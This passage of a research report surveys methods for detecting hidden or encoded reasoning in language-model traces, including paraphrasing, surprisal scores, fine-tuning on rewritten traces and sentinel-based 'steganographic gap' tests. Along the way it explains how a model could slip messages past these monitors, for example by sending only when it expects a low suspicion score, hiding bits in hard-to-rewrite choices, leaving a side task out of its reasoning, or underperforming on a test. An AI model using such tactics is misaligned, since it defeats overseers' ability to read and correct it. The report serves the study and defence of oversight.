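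| Introductions | The answer opens with one of 16 phrases, such as "Sure!" | 4 bits | At most 1 bit |
| Acronyms | A six-character code appears as an invented acronym or name | 30 bits | Sometimes more than 1 bit |
| Scratchpads | A language model invents its own code for each answer | 30 bits | Sometimes more than 1 bit |

To estimate the capacity of each scheme, the researchers counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. If a message has n bits and the decoder gets it exactly right in a fraction f of answers, then

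capacity = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

If the decoder recovers a 4-bit message half the time, the capacity is only about 1.05 bits per answer, rather than 2, because the receiver can't tell which messages are correct. When the recovery rate f is 1/16, the rate for random guessing, the capacity is zero. For long messages, the capacity is close to f × n, where n is the message length in bits. The formula treats a partly recovered message as lost, so it somewhat underestimates the true capacity, but two other approximations gave similar results.

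### How much got through

Several schemes could hide multiple bits in an answer without making it noticeably worse. After the answers were paraphrased, almost all of the schemes carried fewer than 2 bits per answer, which is at most about 3 bits per kilobyte given the average answer length.

Llama 2 7B's ordinary answers contained over 600 bits of entropy per kilobyte. A perfectly secure scheme could hide no more than that, so 3 bits is about 0.5% of the limit.

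Three bits can distinguish between eight possibilities, so one kilobyte leaves little room for hidden reasoning. But the result is a rate, and reasoning traces are now much longer than the answers in this experiment, which averaged about one kilobyte. If the same rate held, a 60-kilobyte trace could carry 180 bits, enough for a message of about 22 characters. The limit is therefore more reassuring about steganographic reasoning, which needs hidden values to be available at each step, than about steganographic messaging, which can spread one short message over a long text.

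The loss of quality depended on the task. On AlpacaEval, rewriting lowered the scores of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8 per cent, even when the answers contained no message. On AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models. These scores were GPT-4's ratings of the reasoning and did not measure whether the final answer was correct.

A context-aware paraphraser could ignore the text and answer the question itself, which would remove any hidden message but lose the benefit of the stronger model's work. To check for this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to write new reasoning for AQUA-RAT with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. They also tried keeping only the final answer. Paraphrasing GPT-4's full reasoning worked better than either alternative and preserved almost all of GPT-4's advantage, so the paraphraser was using what GPT-4 had written.

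### The suspicion score

Paraphrasing was least effective against the most obvious code. A paraphraser may treat an invented acronym as a real term and copy it. Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a second defence, similar to a surprisal filter. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate how suspicious each answer looked from 0 to 1, and they penalised answers that scored above 0.5.

They explain the need for this with a simple calculation. Suppose a message has n bits, and the paraphraser and the decoder each spot it with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, which happens with probability q(1 − q). The capacity is therefore approximately

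nq(1 − q)

With n = 30 and q = 0.5, this is 7.5 bits per answer, or 6.7 bits by the more exact formula above. A better paraphraser does not help much if the decoder improves at the same rate. At q = 0.9, 2.7 bits still get through. To bring the capacity below 1 bit, q would have to exceed about 0.965, or 0.996 for a 300-bit message.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the paraphraser detects every message the decoder can, nothing gets through, however low q is. An overseer would therefore benefit from a paraphraser that detects the same things as the target, but such a paraphraser is also more likely to decode the target's codes and preserve them.

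The suspicion score could rule out the blatant acronyms, and surprisal would probably catch them too. The code used 26 letters and six digits, or 5 bits per character, so a random six-character code has 30 bits of entropy. Any predictor that does not know the message must give such codes an average surprisal of at least 30 bits. If each code took up four tokens, that would be at least 7.5 bits per token, enough to stand out in a short window. A real serial number or product code would stand out too.

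However, an encoder can adapt to a known filter. In another version of the experiment, the encoder checked its answers with the suspicion rater and replaced any suspicious ones with ordinary answers with no message. The acronym scheme then carried an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser, with no suspicion penalty and only a small loss of quality.

The messages were 30 bits long, so by the capacity formula, an average of 2 bits corresponds to the full message getting through in about 8 per cent of answers. A target that only needed to pass on a short password could fail 11 times out of 12 and still succeed. A target that could estimate its own surprisal might use the same strategy against a surprisal monitor, sending a message only when it expected to stay below the threshold.

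### What a paraphraser cannot rewrite

Roger and Greenblatt divide the failures of paraphrasers into limits of generation and limits of understanding. When the limit is generation, the paraphraser understands the text but cannot produce a good alternative. For example, if a program needs a large prime number for encryption, a target could choose one that encodes a message. The paraphraser might realize this and still be unable to generate another suitable prime. A target could also hide information in its choice of an example, and a weaker model may not be able to think of another that works as well.

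A paraphraser with limited understanding can't determine which changes are safe. Suppose a program calls two functions in a row, and the target encodes a bit in their order. Randomizing the order would remove the bit but might also break the program, and the paraphraser may need to understand the whole codebase to determine whether it would.

One remedy is to penalize choices that are hard to rewrite. An evaluator could require the target to use the standard example of a concept, take prime numbers from a common library, or follow a coding style that leaves fewer choices. This gives the target fewer places to hide a message, but it also rules out some good answers.

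In Schulz and colleagues' packing task, a faithful summary has to report which combinations of items the target tried, so ordinary paraphrasing would preserve the values hidden in those combinations. An overseer could keep only the best attempt, but would then lose the record of how the target found it.

*Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found that information carried by the pattern of reasoning steps survives ordinary paraphrasing better than information carried by word choice. It also found that a paraphraser told to flatten the particular pattern removes much of that information.

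Roger and Greenblatt also excluded from their experiments any text designed to exploit a particular paraphraser, such as instructions to copy a passage exactly. They assumed that developers would train the paraphraser after fixing the target's weights, though they did not train one this way themselves. They also warn that if the gap between the best available model and the best trusted one grows, the trusted model may damage the text too much. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite GPT-4's text, which is a gap of one generation, and both models are now several years old.

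### Training on rewritten traces

The programs in Roger and Greenblatt's experiment hid messages on purpose. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger (2025) used paraphrasing to test whether a reasoning model had learned a code by itself during reinforcement learning.

The test used 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematics problems correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote them, following rules that standardized the style. Roger then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original traces and another on the rewritten ones. The base model had not been through the reinforcement learning that might have produced a code. If the original wording carried useful hidden reasoning, the copy trained on it should have solved more problems than the other copy.

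The two copies had very similar accuracy on the MATH dataset. Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They solved far fewer problems, but learning from the rewritten traces instead of the originals again made little difference.

Other versions of the experiment tested whether the traces contributed to performance. Base models trained on empty traces performed poorly, as did models trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The written reasoning therefore helped in some way beyond giving the models extra tokens for computation.

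Roger also deleted words at random, which should damage a fragile code. Deleting 5 per cent of words reduced accuracy slightly and deleting 20 per cent reduced it much more, but the drops were similar for original and rewritten traces. A base model may learn poorly from damaged text, so this result is weak evidence of whether the wording contained a code.

The paraphraser did not always preserve the meaning. In one example, Claude reached the correct answer to a trigonometry problem and wrote that it would double-check the computation, but the paraphraser replaced that statement with "This is wrong". Such changes could make rewritten traces harder to learn from even when the originals hide nothing. Similar accuracy despite these errors makes it a little less likely that the test masked a large loss.

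### How much a small gap rules out

A commenter on the post asked how Roger could tell whether the model used no code or the paraphraser had left the code in place. For example, if the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into a numbered one, a model could learn the converted code.

Roger replied with a rough upper bound. The paraphraser had standardized much of the wording and also varied it at random, so Roger would have been very surprised if less than 20 per cent of any link between wording and reasoning had been broken. If the loss of accuracy is proportional to the share of the link that rewriting breaks, then

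accuracy due to hidden reasoning ≤ observed gap / 0.2

The gap was about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a bound of about 7 points. For comparison, written reasoning as a whole improved accuracy by more than 50 points. Roger acknowledges that the relationship may not be proportional, because a small amount of visible reasoning could account for most of the improvement.

The calculation also multiplies any random error by five. If accuracy was around 80 per cent and the 1,500 test attempts were independent, the difference between the two copies would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The observed gap would then be compatible with no effect, or with a true gap of about 4 points, for which the calculation would give a bound of 20. The result makes it unlikely that most of Claude's mathematical reasoning was encoded in its wording, but a modest share could have been.

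### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic later used the same method on Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the result in the model's 2026 system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. The researchers had a model based on Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase 11,000 mathematics traces from an earlier checkpoint. They gave it a new prompt because the prompt from Roger's study led to more frequent copying of large chunks of text.

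The two copies of the base model then attempted each problem in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 16 times. Their accuracy was very similar. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information that the model uses in its mathematics traces. The competition has only 30 problems, which gives 480 attempts per copy, so a difference of two or three points could easily arise by chance.

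The checkpoint predates the end of training. Anthropic expects the final model to behave similarly, because most of the reinforcement learning was already done and a code would probably develop gradually. That is reasonable, but steganographic reasoning appeared late and fairly suddenly in one of Schulz and colleagues' models, which is a reason to test the version people will use.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same test for Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 mathematics traces and an internal benchmark. Accuracy was again very similar for original and rewritten traces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 also has a section on ruling out encoded content, so the company had made such checks a regular part of its assessments.

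It is less clear whether Anthropic has continued the test. The contents list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on encoded content, though it includes tests of how well the model can control its reasoning trace and how well monitors can read it. September's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also lists control tests. Anthropic may still have run the test for encoded content without giving it a section.

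A published result would have been especially useful for these models. The June card describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its trace. Both findings make it harder to rule out a code by reading the trace, though neither shows that the models use one.

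Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported an evaluation designed to rule out encoded reasoning.

### Why either result can mislead

A gap between the two copies does not prove that the original traces contained a code. Anwar and colleagues point out that the paraphraser may have removed legitimate steps, or that the base model may have found the new style harder to learn. Roger tried to limit the second problem by asking for common formatting. When Roger rewrote each trace in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, accuracy was slightly worse. But Roger had also skipped a length filter for those traces, so the difference is hard to interpret.

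Researchers could estimate how much rewriting ordinarily lowers accuracy by running the test on solutions written by people. If rewriting human solutions lowered accuracy by 4 points and rewriting the target's traces lowered it by 5, only 1 point would need another explanation. The comparison would work best if the human solutions were about as long and detailed as the traces.

The absence of a gap is also ambiguous. The code may survive rewriting, as in the schemes described above. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the base model may instead never learn the code. The copy trained on the original traces would then gain nothing from the hidden content, and both copies would perform equally well even if the target had relied on it.

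Schulz and colleagues' models often needed thousands of training steps to learn steganographic reasoning from examples, which suggests this is a serious weakness. The researchers designed those codes to look innocent, and the target's own base model might more easily learn a code that the target developed itself. Still, brief fine-tuning on about 10,000 traces may not be enough to learn one.

Comparing both copies with the original target would help show whether the target needed hidden reasoning. Suppose the target solves 90 per cent of the problems. If the copies trained on the original and rewritten traces also solve 90 per cent, training on the rewritten traces was enough to match the target's accuracy, and hidden reasoning was probably unnecessary. If both copies solve only 70 per cent, the 20-point gap might come from ordinary limits on what a model can learn from examples, or from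 a code that neither copy learned.

Researchers could also test the procedure by giving a target a known code, such as Roger and Greenblatt's opening sentences, and running the whole procedure on its traces. If no gap appeared, then finding no gap in an ordinary model would be very little evidence that it has no hidden reasoning. Researchers could repeat this with codes of different difficulty to find out which ones the test can detect.

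The test can also detect only hidden content that helps the model solve the chosen problems, which were mathematical in all three experiments described here. A model that used a code only to plan sabotage, or to send a message to another model, would do no worse at mathematics without it. A model also has little obvious reason to hide its working in mathematics. A commenter on Roger's post raised this concern and noted that pressure to write short traces might encourage hidden reasoning. Roger replied that developers could control the length of Claude's traces, but all the traces in the test came from runs with a fairly high limit.

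The test cannot detect reasoning that a model leaves out of its chain of thought. In another evaluation in the Opus 4.6 system card, the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Both copies of a base model would learn from traces with the same omissions, so comparing the copies could not reveal what was missing. Anthropic similarly notes in relation to Mythos Preview that a model without encoded reasoning may still leave out information that a monitor needs.

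### Rewriting during reasoning

A more direct test would paraphrase each paragraph of the target's reasoning as soon as the target writes it, then have the target continue from the paraphrase. If accuracy stayed the same, the target could not have depended much on the original wording. This test would not require a base model to learn the code, because the target itself would be doing the reasoning.

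The difficulty is that interruptions can distract a model even when it has no hidden reasoning. In an exploratory experiment, Roger found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks reduced its accuracy on MATH by 7 per cent, before any rewriting. That drop is five times the accuracy gap Roger found between original and rewritten traces.

Training the target to work with rewritten text might remove this handicap, but the target could then learn a version of its code that survives paraphrasing. An alternative is to train one copy of the model on traces that contain the block markers but keep their original wording, then compare its accuracy with and without rewriting. Both conditions would include the interruptions, so any difference would have to come from the new text, though the cause could still be that its unfamiliar style distracts the model.

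### Surprisal and paraphrasing compared

Scoring a trace takes less compute than rewriting it, because a paraphraser has to generate the new text token by token. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that using GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite GPT-4's output in October 2023 added only 5 per cent to the price but 50 per cent to the waiting time, because the smaller model was only twice as fast. The training test takes far more compute than either. Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint because the test was so demanding, so developers can realistically run it on some versions of a model but not on every trace.

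The table compares what the three methods can do about each kind of concealment. It combines the results above with inferences from how the methods work.

| What is in the trace | Surprisal score | Rewriting as a defence | Training on rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted reasoning | May rise after the gap | No effect | No gap expected |
| Encoded reasoning | Usually high at first | May copy or delete the code | Gap possible if the base model learns the code |
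| Message in word choice | Often normal | Removes most of it | No gap unless the message helps with the problem |
| Steganographic reasoning in word choice | Often normal | Removes most of it if done during reasoning | Gap possible if the base model learns the code |
| Information in arbitrary choices, such as examples | Often normal | Often survives | Gap unlikely |
| Language drift with nothing hidden | Often high | Replaces odd wording | Possible false gap |

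Measuring surprisal leaves the trace unchanged and shows an overseer where to look. Paraphrasing can remove a hidden message even from a trace that looks normal, but an overseer who relied only on paraphrasing would never learn that the target had tried to hide something, and so could not investigate. The overseer should keep the original trace, because a paraphrase is poor evidence for a later inquiry.

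### Scoring a trace before and after rewriting

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to score the original trace first and then pass only the rewritten version to the next reader. The order matters because scoring only the rewritten text would miss irregular spacing, odd words and anything else the paraphraser had removed.

An overseer could also score both the original trace and the rewritten one, then subtract one score from the other. Because the two traces share a subject, a problem and roughly the same argument, this could reduce the variation between topics that makes small shifts in surprisal hard to detect. Mireshghallah and colleagues used a score based on a similar idea for machine-written text.

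The following scores, in bits per token, are invented.

| Original trace | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest algebra | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Honest topology | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Algebra with a crude private code | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Algebra with a message in equally likely synonyms | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Honest algebra in unusual jargon | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

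Topology would look far more suspicious than the private code on raw scores, but the differences would rank them correctly. If subtraction reduced the standard deviation between topics from the 0.2 bits assumed earlier to 0.05 bits, a shift of 0.1 bits would be two standard deviations instead of half of one.

The last two rows show two limits of the difference in scores. It misses a message encoded in the choice between equally likely synonyms, because the message does not raise the original score and rewriting therefore does not lower it. It also cannot distinguish jargon from the private code, because the paraphraser replaces both with ordinary words and so produces the same difference.

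The paraphraser's style would also affect the result. Rewriting can raise surprisal by making a trace more formal, or lower it by making the wording more uniform, even when the original contains no hidden reasoning. The overseer would need to measure the usual change in surprisal on trusted traces and use the same paraphraser, prompt and sampling settings each time. Averaging over several paraphrases would reduce random variation but require more compute.

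It might be more useful to look at what the paraphraser leaves unchanged. It tends to copy things it cannot reword, such as names, constants and invented acronyms. A copied item with high surprisal could have carried a message through the defence. Most such items would be harmless, and many would no longer have high surprisal if the predictor were given the problem and any documents the target had read. A reviewer could then ask where each remaining item came from and whether the target needed it.

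Roger and Greenblatt counted recovered messages, and Anthropic compared accuracy, so their experiments do not show how well either of these scores would work. Roger and Greenblatt's setup would suit such a test because it produces answers with and without known messages and already includes a paraphraser. Researchers could score each answer before and after paraphrasing, then check whether the score identifies the answers whose messages survive, since detection would be most valuable where paraphrasing has failed.

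## Measuring what a trace lets each model do

Surprisal and paraphrasing deal with the wording of a trace. An overseer can also test how much the trace helps different models reach an answer. This test compares the target with a sentinel, a comparable model that the overseer has to trust. If the trace helps the target much more than it helps the sentinel, the target is probably getting something from the text that the sentinel cannot.

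This test can work even when a code leaves no sign in the surprisal, as in the earlier example of "big" and "large". If the hidden digit helps the target model answer, a sentinel that doesn't know the code won't get that help.

### Surprisal about the answer

An overseer can measure how useful a trace is to a model by scoring the correct answer instead of the tokens of the trace. Suppose a model that sees only the question gives the correct answer a probability of 1/16, which is a surprisal of 4 bits. After reading the trace, it gives the answer a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit, so the trace reduced the model's surprisal by 3 bits.

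The surprisal of a correct answer is also known as log loss. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define V-information as the average fall in log loss:

V-information = mean surprisal without the trace − mean surprisal with the trace

V is the set of models available to the reader, and each mean is the lowest any model in V can achieve. The same trace can therefore contain a lot of V-information for one reader and none for another.

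Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message can contain as much information about an enemy's plans as the original, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Its V-information is close to zero for a reader who can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message raises its V-information but not Shannon's measure, which no processing can raise.

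V-information is never negative, because its definition allows the model to ignore the text. But the value for a single case can be negative if the model would have done better without the text, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out.

Anwar and colleagues generalize V-information by replacing log loss with any measure of success, such as accuracy. They argue that comparing probabilities between models is unreliable and sensitive to style, and that overseers usually care more about accuracy. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) found that accuracy loosely tracks V-information, but the two can diverge. For example, if a trace raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the model gains 2 bits, but its accuracy does not improve if it always picks the likeliest answer and still gives a wrong one a probability of 0.5.

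### The steganographic gap

The steganographic gap is the target's gain from the trace minus the sentinel's gain. Dividing it by the target's gain gives the normalised gap, which is at most 1 when both gains are non-negative.

Suppose both models get 40 per cent of questions right on their own. With the trace, the target gets 90 per cent and the sentinel 50 per cent. The trace adds 50 points for the target and 10 for the sentinel, so the gap is 40 points. The normalised gap is 0.8, meaning the sentinel missed 80 per cent of the target's gain. Gains of 1 point and 0.2 points would also give 0.8, so the normalised gap means little unless the two gains are reported with it.

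Anwar and colleagues measure each model's gain by telling it to answer immediately, first from the question alone and then with the trace. If a model does worse with the trace, they count its gain as zero, since it could have ignored the text. The method avoids the circularity described earlier because it needs no collection of innocent traces, but it depends heavily on the choice of sentinel.

### Enciphered traces

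Anwar and colleagues tested the gap on simulated encodings. They use "steganographic" and "encoded" interchangeably, and most of their main experiments involve encoded reasoning as this report defines it.

The first experiment used ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote traces for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The researchers enciphered each word with a certain probability before giving the trace to each sentinel, while the target always received the original. One sentinel was the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the other was a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The table shows their results in percentage points of accuracy. The target's accuracy gain was always about 59 points.

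| Share of words enciphered | 14B sentinel's gain | Gap | 3B sentinel's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.4 | −1.0 | 77.9 | −19.1 |
| 20% | 55.9 | 2.7 | 64.0 | −5.5 |
| 50% | 34.9 | 23.9 | 34.1 | 24.6 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 51.6 | 6.7 | 51.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 59.2 | 0 | 58.9 |

With the 14B sentinel, the gap rose smoothly as the cipher covered more of the trace. The target never had to read the cipher, so the result shows that the measure responds to a known difference in access, not that the target could reason in ROT13.

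The 3B sentinel's gaps are negative because it starts from a lower accuracy. Without a trace, it solved 15 per cent of the problems, against 32 per cent for the target. With an unenciphered trace, both solved more than 90 per cent, so the sentinel gained more. Its lower starting point can hide a real code. When 20 per cent of the words were enciphered, the gap was still negative, even though the sentinel reached only 79 per cent and the target reached 91 per cent. An overseer should therefore look at all four accuracies as well as the gap.

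The gap also depends on which task the overseer chooses. ROT13 leaves digits unchanged, so in the experiment above the researchers had first written the numbers out as words. In another version they left the digits alone and added a sentence expressing evaluation awareness, such as "I am in evaluation mode", to half of the traces. The sentinel could still use the digits to solve the GSM8K problems, and the gap was less than 1 point. But it did no better than chance at telling which traces contained the added sentence. It was right 50 per cent of the time and the target 95 per cent, a gap of 45 points on the same kind of trace.

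### Private codewords

In a more realistic experiment, the target wrote the code itself. Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of coin flips. The first copy reasoned normally. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could use either those words or "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

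When the copy with four codewords was the target and the normal copy was the sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. The trace added 52 points to the target's accuracy and only about 4 to the sentinel's. The gap fell to 0.29 when the two-codeword copy replaced the normal copy as the sentinel. It was 0.70 when the two-codeword copy was the target and the normal copy was the sentinel. In these last two pairings, the sentinel lacked two of the target's codewords, so the number of codewords a sentinel lacks is a poor guide to the size of the gap.

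Giving the sentinel more time to think reduced the gap. The researchers made two ordinary Qwen models keep reasoning about the two-codeword traces by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. With more thinking tokens, the sentinels more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant. A gap measured from immediate answers may therefore reflect a code that the sentinel could break if it had longer to think. The researchers instructed the sentinels not to solve the puzzle from scratch, since that would raise their accuracy without any decoding.

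The gap can also be used to train a paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the four-codeword traces, rewarding it for closing the gap and penalising it if the target could no longer answer correctly. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. The sentinel's gain rose from 3.5 to 48 points while the target's stayed at 51, so both models could use the rewritten traces. A paraphraser trained without the reward for closing the gap left it at 0.91.

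An overseer would learn more from such a translation than from a paraphrase that destroyed the message. However, the paraphraser was trained on one simple code with known answers, and it could also have closed the gap by stating the final result plainly. Training the paraphraser at least puts no direct pressure on the target's trace.

### Sentinels from the same family

Anwar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model wrote programs with a backdoor, and the researchers tested whether a reader could recover the secret input from the enciphered trace. The table compares four sentinels after fine-tuning on 5,000 and 6,000 examples.

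| Sentinel | Normalised gap, 5,000 | Normalised gap, 6,000 | Gap in points, 5,000 | Gap in points, 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.21 | 0.30 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 56.3 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.35 | 47.7 | 8.2 |

The GPT-4.1 sentinels, which belong to the target's own family, had smaller gaps than the newer GPT-5 models. Shared ways of splitting or representing text may have helped them decode the cipher. But the GPT-5 models often returned empty answers when given enciphered text, perhaps because of their safety training. The test counted these as failures to find the secret, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from belonging to the target's family. A fairer comparison would count empty answers separately. The cipher also left numbers unchanged, which may have let some sentinels find the secret without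 decoding the words around it.

Anwar and colleagues describe the gap as growing steadily with training. Between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, the normalised gap grew for three of the four sentinels, but the gap in points shrank for all four. By then, the target's own gain had fallen from 87 to 23.5 points, so GPT-5's perfect score of 1.00 comes from traces that the target could rarely use.

If family resemblance does help, an overseer faces the same dilemma as in choosing a predictor, because the gap would not reveal any code that a related sentinel shared.

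### A signal that any reader can use

In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then predicted the decision from its own summary. English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants were always accepted. Training penalized any mention of nationality, and the model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one.

The untrained version of the model, acting as the sentinel, predicted the decision from these summaries with 88 per cent accuracy, matching the target. Because the sentinel started lower, it gained about twice as much as the target, so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the signal isn't steganographic in their sense, since any capable reader can use it.

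That is consistent with their definition, but the result should not reassure an overseer who wants to know why the model rejects people. The summaries did not disclose that a decision was based on nationality, and neither model could name the nationality from them. Farquhar and colleagues, whose loan task Anwar and colleagues adapted, found that after much longer training the model switched from using tone to using a private code, which did produce a gap. Anwar and colleagues could not reproduce this stage because their training became unstable.

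The researchers used fine-tuning to plant six codes in loan summaries. These included the use of capital letters in headings, the choice between "employment" and "job", and favourable or unfavourable readings of the same facts. The gap was between 27 and 52 points for all six codes. Two of them were based on meaning, and neither paraphraser in the study could remove those.

One of those gaps was partly an artefact of writing style. The sentinel had learned from short, ordinary summaries, and it approved nearly everyone when given the longer style that came with the capitalized headings. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent, which cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. Language drift could inflate a gap in the same way.

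The code based on favourable readings resembles the tone signal, yet it produced a gap of 28 points. This may be because the sentinel in this experiment had been trained on ordinary summaries, where tone did not reveal the decision, and the one in the tone experiment had not.

### What the test requires

A positive gap means that the sentinel could not use something in the trace. The trace may contain a code, or the sentinel may be less capable. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that strong models could use other models' compact traces with almost no loss, while weaker models benefited only partly and sometimes failed to give an answer that the trace already stated. A target that writes tersely but hides nothing could therefore show a large gap with a weak sentinel.

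Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several sentinels. If the gap persists with stronger sentinels, a code becomes a more likely explanation. This works less well for the most capable targets, because an overseer may have no comparable trusted model.

The opposite error can occur when a trace ends with its answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) notes that a trace may help another model by giving it partial reasoning or merely by containing the answer. A sentinel that copies the last line does as well as the target even if the rest of the trace is encoded. Cutting the trace off before the answer would prevent this.

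To produce a gap, the hidden content must also be useful for the test. A watermark identifying the model's developer could appear in every sentence and leave no gap, because it wouldn't help anyone solve a problem. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tests, some hidden message would leave no gap on any of them. They recommend choosing tests based on specific threats, because adding tests can reduce the number of undetected messages but not eliminate them.

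A message may also depend on something missing from the test. Suppose the correct answer is 0 or 1, and the target will see a file containing a random 0 or 1 only after deployment. The trace hides a 0 if the answer matches the file and a 1 if it doesn't. The target can work out the answer from the hidden digit and the file together, but the digit alone gives no information about the answer, so even the target gains nothing from it during the test. The test would also miss a message that the target acts on only weeks later, because the effects would come after the test had ended.

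A target that recognizes the test could underperform to reduce its gain. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds. A target that ignored the trace completely would look suspicious, so it would have to guess how well the sentinel would do, and the overseer can keep the sentinel's identity secret. The paper doesn't test this argument experimentally.

### Changing the trace and asking the target again

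The gap can't reveal omitted reasoning, because neither model can use steps that aren't in the trace. Liu and colleagues propose three measures that need no sentinel. Each one compares the target's surprisal about its own answer before and after a change to the trace.

- Necessity: they remove the trace and tell the target not to reason.
- Paraphrasability: another model rewrites the trace, keeping its meaning.
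- Substantivity: they replace the trace with one of the same length about an unrelated task.

If the surprisal is s with the original trace and t after the change, necessity and substantivity are both

(t − s) / (t + s)

Paraphrasability has the opposite sign convention, so it is negative when paraphrasing the trace raises the answer's surprisal. Suppose a target's answer has surprisal 0.5 bits after its own trace and 4.5 bits without any trace. Necessity is then 4/5, or 0.8. If the surprisal is also 4.5 bits after a paraphrase, paraphrasability is −0.8, which suggests that the target relied on the exact wording.

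The table shows the pattern Liu and colleagues expected for each kind of reasoning. In "internalized" reasoning, the target still needs to write something, but the content doesn't matter.

| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalized | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
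| Post-hoc rationalization | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |

To test the measures, the researchers fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think on three tasks, including finding the largest island in a grid. One copy learned to write its steps using a codebook, another to write about an unrelated task before answering, and another to justify an answer already supplied in the prompt. The measure designed for each problem moved in the expected direction compared with a copy trained on ordinary traces.

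The signals appeared at different times. On the island task, paraphrasability was most informative early in training and then became less so, so a developer who checked only the final version could have missed the code. The copies trained on encoded and internalized reasoning had trouble staying accurate, which may have distorted some of the results.

The test of post-hoc rationalization was easy to pass. The prompt still contained the correct answer when the researchers removed the trace, so the trace could hardly have been necessary. A harder test would use a target that had reached the answer without being given it.

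The formula can also exaggerate tiny changes. Surprisals of 0.001 and 0.009 bits give the same necessity, 0.8, as surprisals of 0.5 and 4.5 bits, although in the first case the probability of the answer falls only from 99.9 to 99.4 per cent. Reporting both surprisals alongside the ratio would be sensible. Liu and colleagues add that some models may do badly without a normal trace merely because they have never had to answer without one.

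### Reading the target's activations

If these tests suggest a code, an overseer with access to the target's internals can try to decode it. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT13 and its answers in English. They then tried to recover the reasoning without using the cipher.

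The main tool was the logit lens, which converts the activations from a middle layer into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. While the model was writing an enciphered word, the lens often predicted the English word from the middle-to-late layers. A small model turned these words into a readable paragraph, and a larger one compared it with the true reasoning. Keeping only the words that the lens predicted confidently gave the best reconstructions.

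ROT13 is an easy case because every enciphered word has an exact English equivalent. The researchers also used a light form of fine-tuning that may have left the model's English representations mostly intact. A code that developed during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English words. Still, an overseer could give the decoded text to the sentinel and measure the gap again. If the sentinel's gain rose close to the target's, the decoding probably recovered the information that helped the target.

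### Choosing traces with a surprise score

Measuring a gap takes far more computation than scoring a trace. For each question, with five traces and ten answers per trace, two models produce 100 short answers, plus 20 without a trace. A surprise score could therefore serve as the low-compute first screen that Anwar and colleagues recommend.

The screening should select groups of traces, because a gap in accuracy is an average and is weak evidence about a single trace. If an overseer measures each of the four accuracies on n independent questions, the gap has a standard error of up to 1/√n. With that maximum error, a gap of 40 points reaches three standard errors at 56 questions per accuracy, and a gap of 10 points reaches it at 900.

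Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 traces contain a careless code that produces a 40-point gap, and the overseer can test 1,500 traces. A random sample would contain about 15 coded traces, and its average gap of 0.4 points would be too small to detect with a standard error of about 2.6. If half of the 1,500 traces with the highest surprisal contained the code, their average gap would be 20 points, which is easy to detect. Selecting by surprisal doesn't help if the code does not affect surprisal, so some of the tests should still go to random traces.

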